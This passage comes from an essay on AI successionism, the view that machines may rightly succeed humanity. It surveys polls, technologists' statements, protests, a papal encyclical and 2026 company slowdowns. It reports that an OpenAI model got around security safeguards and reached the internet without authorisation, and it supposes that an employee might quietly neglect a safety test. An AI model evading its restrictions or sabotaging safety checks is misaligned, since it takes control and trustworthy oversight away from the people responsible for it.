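Comparing responses to the version with nobody left and the version with conscious machines would show how much people care about having a successor. With 2,000 participants, researchers could measure a view held by 5 per cent of people to within about one percentage point overall, and to within about two points for each of the four versions. If many people changed their answers between the two rounds without having read anything, we should not take the first round very seriously.

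### What a majority can settle

A large majority against building superintelligence would not prove that building it is wrong. In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021, 94 per cent did. The 1958 majority was mistaken, and a successionist could say the same about people who now prefer humans to machines.

Opinion about machines may also change. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the experts' median forecast was that, ten years after someone creates conscious AI, 60 per cent of citizens would believe it exists. Such a change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because the same experts thought people might come to this belief through emotional attachment to AI or media hype, and companies can design products to encourage both.

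Majority opinion bears more on who may decide than on what is right. A company that builds a machine most people would forbid can't claim to act on their behalf, even if its founders are right about ethics. The founders would have to persuade the public first, as campaigners for interracial marriage did.

The existing polls are still a poor substitute for a decision. Respondents answer in seconds, without hearing opposing arguments, and nothing happens as a result. Most respondents are also American, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people superintelligence would affect.

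## What supporters and opponents have said and done

Most people who answer polls about superintelligence have hardly thought about it before, but people who build AI or campaign against it have thought about it for years, and some have acted on their conclusions. These builders and campaigners have said much more about whether AI development should go ahead than about whether human beings should last.

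### Page, Musk and effective accelerationism

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument about AI that he heard between Larry Page and Elon Musk at a party in the Napa Valley. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that these minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and at times Page accused him of speciesism. Page has said little about this in public. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave millions of dollars, so the account may favour Musk. If it is accurate, Page welcomed digital minds because he expected them to be good, which doesn't imply that he wanted humans to die.

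In 2014 Musk posted that he hoped humanity was not just a "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appears to be one, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts. Both posts are predictions, but he expressed a preference only in the first. Between the two posts he helped to found OpenAI, signed a call for a pause in AI development, and started his own AI company.

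Richard Sutton has asked whether our extinction would be so bad. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he said that biological extinction was not the point, because human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". The article also quotes him as saying that "we should not resist succession". Yoshua Bengio replied that what Page and Sutton want amounts to playing dice with humanity.

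Sutton also compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't want one, but they do take matches away from toddlers, and societies restrain adults who try to kill people. The comparison therefore supports treating conscious machines decently, but doesn't justify giving up all control over them.

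Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", turned similar ideas into a movement in 2022 and called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, that position allows for AI replacing humans but doesn't require it.

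Verdon argues from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. He says that life began this way and that futures with more of this activity are exponentially more likely, so people should help speed it up. He treats a prediction as a recommendation, as people do when they appeal to evolution. The fact that a process, such as a forest fire, quickly turns free energy into entropy is not a reason to start it.

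Many people who like e/acc may care more about speeding up technology than about the movement's physics arguments. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a 2023 manifesto, but he also wrote that people will always be "the masters of technology", so he expected humans to stay in charge. Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but we can't infer from that remark what he thought of human extinction.

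### Faggella's symposia

Daniel Faggella, who would give the future to a conscious "worthy successor" even if it didn't share human values, held two gatherings in 2025 that journalists attended. The first was in June, at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, drawing on a report in *Wired*, quotes his claim that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He told *Wired* that people at the big AI companies know their work is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. He was promoting his own event and didn't say how he knew what those people believed.

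Samuel attended the second, held in September at the New York Academy of Sciences, on condition that she named only the keynote speakers she quoted. She reports that people came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. The audience applauded loudly after Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and asked whether humanity was really the best torch to carry its flame.

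The guests did not all want the same future. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he hoped people would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was "okay" with humans not surviving, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which have learned from human writing. Either future might be fatal for anyone outside the biologist's select group.

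Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". But when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If that is even roughly true, successionism is rare. It could still be influential if successionists build AI, but the guest list is weak evidence that they do. Carson went to disagree, and Samuel went as a reporter, so we can't assume that the AI company employees who attended were all successionists.

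Samuel also warns that successionists are gaining political power. She points out that several rich technologists who have embraced the idea want to found space colonies or self-governing cities that no democratic government controls. But people can want to escape governments without wanting machines to replace humanity. Peter Thiel, one of her examples, said after some hesitation that the human race should survive.

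### Davis's bet on superintelligence

According to *Wired*, one of the speakers in San Francisco was the writer Ginevra Davis. In her essay "The Silicon Man", for Arena, she asks whether building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital minds have great advantages over brains, since they can copy themselves, test improvements on the copies and keep the ones that work.
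2. Computer chips need billions of precisely arranged parts, so they can't form by themselves. Carbon compounds can, and can then evolve.
3. Carbon-based minds therefore had to come first and build the digital ones.
4. So building digital minds is what humans are for, in the sense that a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts.

The comparison with the finch doesn't work. Finches have nut-cracking beaks because earlier birds that were better at cracking nuts left more offspring. None of our ancestors left more offspring by building a superintelligence, because nobody had built one. If the first three steps are right, humans are a necessary stage on the way to digital minds. But lightning may have been a necessary stage on the way to life, and we don't say that it exists for our sake.

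Davis admits that having a purpose is not enough. She cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which we learn that aliens bred us for food. This would explain why we exist, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. She therefore has to show that the superintelligence would be good, and she offers a bet. Her bet is that if anything truly matters, that fact is part of the universe and a mind far cleverer than ours should be able to find it, while if nothing matters, we lose nothing when a machine destroys us.

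The bet leaves out the possibility, which Bernard Williams defended, that things matter to human beings without mattering to the universe. If Williams is right, a machine with other concerns could destroy everything that matters to us without making any mistake. At 17, Yudkowsky declared building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". Davis thinks he came to fear superintelligence because he stopped believing in any intrinsic good or bad. But the fear Yudkowsky explains in *Value is Fragile* is that a clever machine might not care about what is good, which could be true even if some things are intrinsically good or bad.

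She thinks people can probably do nothing to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, and she writes that "the die has been cast". These views leave little room for resistance, though she doesn't tell readers to build faster.

### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit explains why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Most people who work on AI know the argument that it might kill everyone, yet they are helping to build it, and few people want to see themselves as villains. They may also grieve that machines will make their own skills obsolete, dread extinction, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and struggle to reconcile the danger with their experience that technology usually makes life better.

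Kulveit argues that a story will spread among these people if it tells them that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. People assemble the story from ideas that already circulate, such as that humans are cruel apes, that preferring humans is bigotry, that AIs are our children, or that progress is inevitable, and they repeat the combinations that best relieve the discomfort. Successionism is one result, but Kulveit thinks that other ways of relieving the discomfort are more popular, including the belief that it is better for good people to build powerful AI before bad people do.

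If his account is right, successionism should be more common the closer people are to building advanced AI, which researchers could test with a survey. But the same pattern could also arise because people who already like the idea of a successor are more inclined to take jobs at AI companies.

Explaining a belief in this way doesn't refute it, but it can make other people's agreement weaker evidence for it. A patient may believe that a drug works because she badly wants to recover, and the drug may work anyway. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that successionism is right, and that 10 per cent of AI engineers would come to accept it if it were right and 8 per cent if it were wrong. When you learn that one engineer, chosen at random, accepts it, your estimate should rise to about 24 per cent. If the pressure to believe made engineers equally likely to accept successionism whether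 it was right or wrong, your estimate should stay at 20 per cent, not fall.

One commenter objected that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection seems fair, since campaigners against superintelligence can also see themselves as heroes, and they have friends and employers who share their views. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of AI pessimism and has made notes on it.

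Social pressure can also favour building AI fast. In a June 2026 interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while founders gain status with slogans about replacing all human labour.

In an appendix, Kulveit argues against successionism itself. His best argument is that its supporters often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had shown that the kind likely to happen if nobody prevents it is good. He allows that a wiser humanity might eventually choose to hand over control, but he wants people to become much wiser first.

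### Letters and protests since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. They asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so they were thinking about succession as well as safety. But they wrote that they did not want to halt AI development in general. No leading company agreed to the pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

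Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues complained that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Gebru and Bender did not want machines to replace humanity, but they thought that treating this as the main danger made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

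In October 2025 the Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories included Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry, who added that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". People with such different politics could agree partly because the statement doesn't say what humanity should do once the conditions are met. It could be signed by someone who hopes to build a worthy successor in 50 years or by someone who hopes nobody ever does.

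PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises legal protests and wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and control them democratically. It says most of its members are techno-optimists. Stop AI, a smaller group in California, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. In September 2025 one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office.

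Violence by others can change how the public sees peaceful campaigners, as Kaczynski's bombings did for the neo-Luddites of the 1990s. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group says it is committed to non-violence.

### Opposition to data centres

Anger about AI in the United States has mostly taken the form of protests and votes against data centres, according to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, found that by March 2025 local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to the water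 and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city.

These campaigners have stopped more construction than the people who sign letters about superintelligence, but they don't necessarily oppose superintelligence. Someone who worries about their electricity bill may use AI every day, and might welcome the same data center in the next county or accept it nearby if the company paid for new power lines. People who worry about superintelligence sometimes hope to ally with the campaigners. Such an alliance could slow the companies down, but it might not last if the companies offered cheap power and quiet cooling fans.

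### The Pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on human dignity in the age of AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), says that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human", as quoted in Vox. Samuel treats this as an example of the most common reply to successionism, that people should use technology to cure diseases and relieve suffering but not to enhance the species.

Still, Leo does not oppose AI itself. In November 2025 he wrote that technological innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and asked AI developers to use moral judgement. When he was elected, he said he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution in 1891 by defending workers' rights without calling for an end to factories.

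Samuel finds the reply inadequate because human beings have never stayed the same. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, she says, and algorithms are now changing how we pay attention. This would be a good objection to someone who wanted to freeze human biology, but a duty to remain "profoundly human" could mean keeping our capacity for love and responsibility, which people might do even if their bodies changed a great deal. Catholics would still reject replacement, since they believe God made human beings in his image.

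### Companies that slowed themselves down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that progress might outrun researchers' ability to understand and control AI systems. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies can't deal with the risks alone and called for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business. President Trump took the opposite view, vowing later that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

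That September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it did so after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI was responding to an incident, whereas the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a pause as a precaution and got none.

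Anthropic, by contrast, said that no incident prompted its own delay. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

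About seven million people, or 0.09 per cent of everyone alive, die in six weeks. If the risk from superintelligence is 10 per cent and all of AI's benefits also arrive six weeks late, then by a rough estimate from the earlier calculations, such a delay is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Better security could plausibly do that, but nobody has measured whether it will.

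Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. If each generation of models took six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by only about 8 per cent.

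Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argue that AI should make people more powerful, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they think even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

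OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate but an odd way to compare machines with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than human volunteers did, although nobody thought those models were cleverer than people. Later training can also make a model much better at planning or hacking while doing little to improve its predictions. OpenAI would use other tests as well, and a workable limit would probably depend on those.

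In a post about the essay, Altman wrote: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." This is some way from his earlier boast that nobody could outaccelerate him. But he also wrote that the limits on AI can rise "as human capabilities grow". If brain implants or genetic changes made people much cleverer, his rule would allow much cleverer machines too. He wants people to stay in control but does not say that they must remain unchanged.

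Critics of these companies question both their motives and their ambition. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, asks whether the companies want safety or a strategic retreat. A leading company could benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. But both companies gave up some of their lead over competitors, which they didn't need to do just to look responsible, so their motives were probably mixed.

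In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it asks for far too little. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

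Lifland and Amodei agree that the United States should not let China win an AI race, but they disagree about how long safety work will take and whether a deal is possible. Neither relies on a claim about whether the human form should last.

### Where their words place them

The table includes only what people have said for themselves, so some of its entries are blank.

| Who | AI development | Future of human beings |
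|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Don't resist it | Replacement is acceptable |
| Verdon | As fast as possible | No allegiance to biology |
| Davis | Humanity's purpose | We may be a step towards better minds |
| Altman | Continue, within limits | People keep control, but may change |
| Amodei | Continue, more slowly | People keep governing themselves |
| Trump | Don't slow down | |
| Lifland | Pause, then negotiate | |
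| PauseAI | Pause until safe and under democratic control | |
| Stop AI | Ban superintelligence for good | Humanity must survive |
| Leo XIV | Continue, with moral judgement | Remain profoundly human |

Supporters and opponents of AI development most often leave open the question of whether human beings should stay as they are. An organisation that wants an AI treaty has good reason to do so, because it needs support from both transhumanists and bishops. Politicians have even less reason to discuss the question, since nobody has asked them to vote on it.

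People whose entries look alike may still disagree. Altman and Leo both want human beings to stay in charge, but Altman mentions that growing human capabilities would justify cleverer machines. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei looks forward to people having full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Both executives could accept a gradual transformation of human beings without changing their minds.

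"Neo-Luddite" fits hardly any of the people in the table. PauseAI, the signatories of the 2025 statement and Lifland can all say what would end the halt they want. Amodei and Altman are building the technology. The label fits Stop AI best, because the group opposes one technology permanently and has not named any discovery that would change its mind, but it could wrongly suggest hostility to machines in general. Opponents of data centres resemble the original Luddites of Nottinghamshire more than the Luddites' 20th-century admirers, because many object to the terms on which a company wants to install its machines.

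### Whether beliefs about succession drive decisions

Several writers think that the private beliefs of a few technologists are shaping AI for everyone. Liz Bucar argues this in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (*Time*, 2026). According to Qureshi's summary of their interview, Sun attributes this influence to the fact that so few people can build the most advanced systems, which gives their personal preferences unusual weight.

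This is plausible, but hard to prove from what companies do. Suppose one chief executive hopes that machines will replace us, another hopes they will cure cancer, and a third only wants to become rich. All three would raise money, buy chips and hire researchers. Competition would push them all to hurry, so we couldn't tell from their speed which one was the successionist.

What executives have done about controlling AI might show whether they are successionists. Successionists oppose alignment, so a company they ran should spend little on it and object to building an off switch into its systems. Anthropic has moved staff to alignment and security, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models after one escaped its restrictions. These decisions are evidence that successionists don't set policy at either company. Some employees could still be successionists, and one who wanted machines to take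 over might neglect a safety test without telling anyone why.

Public statements may also have become less reliable evidence of private belief. In 2015 Page could defend digital minds at a party without worrying about voters. By late 2026 newspapers were asking executives whether they meant to hand over the world to AI, and any executive who meant to would have had strong reasons to deny it. Investigators could learn more from internal documents and from evaluators with access to the companies' staff. Amodei wants a law that would give independent evaluators such access, but he proposes it to check whether companies follow their safety rules, not to find out what their employees hope will happen to humanity.
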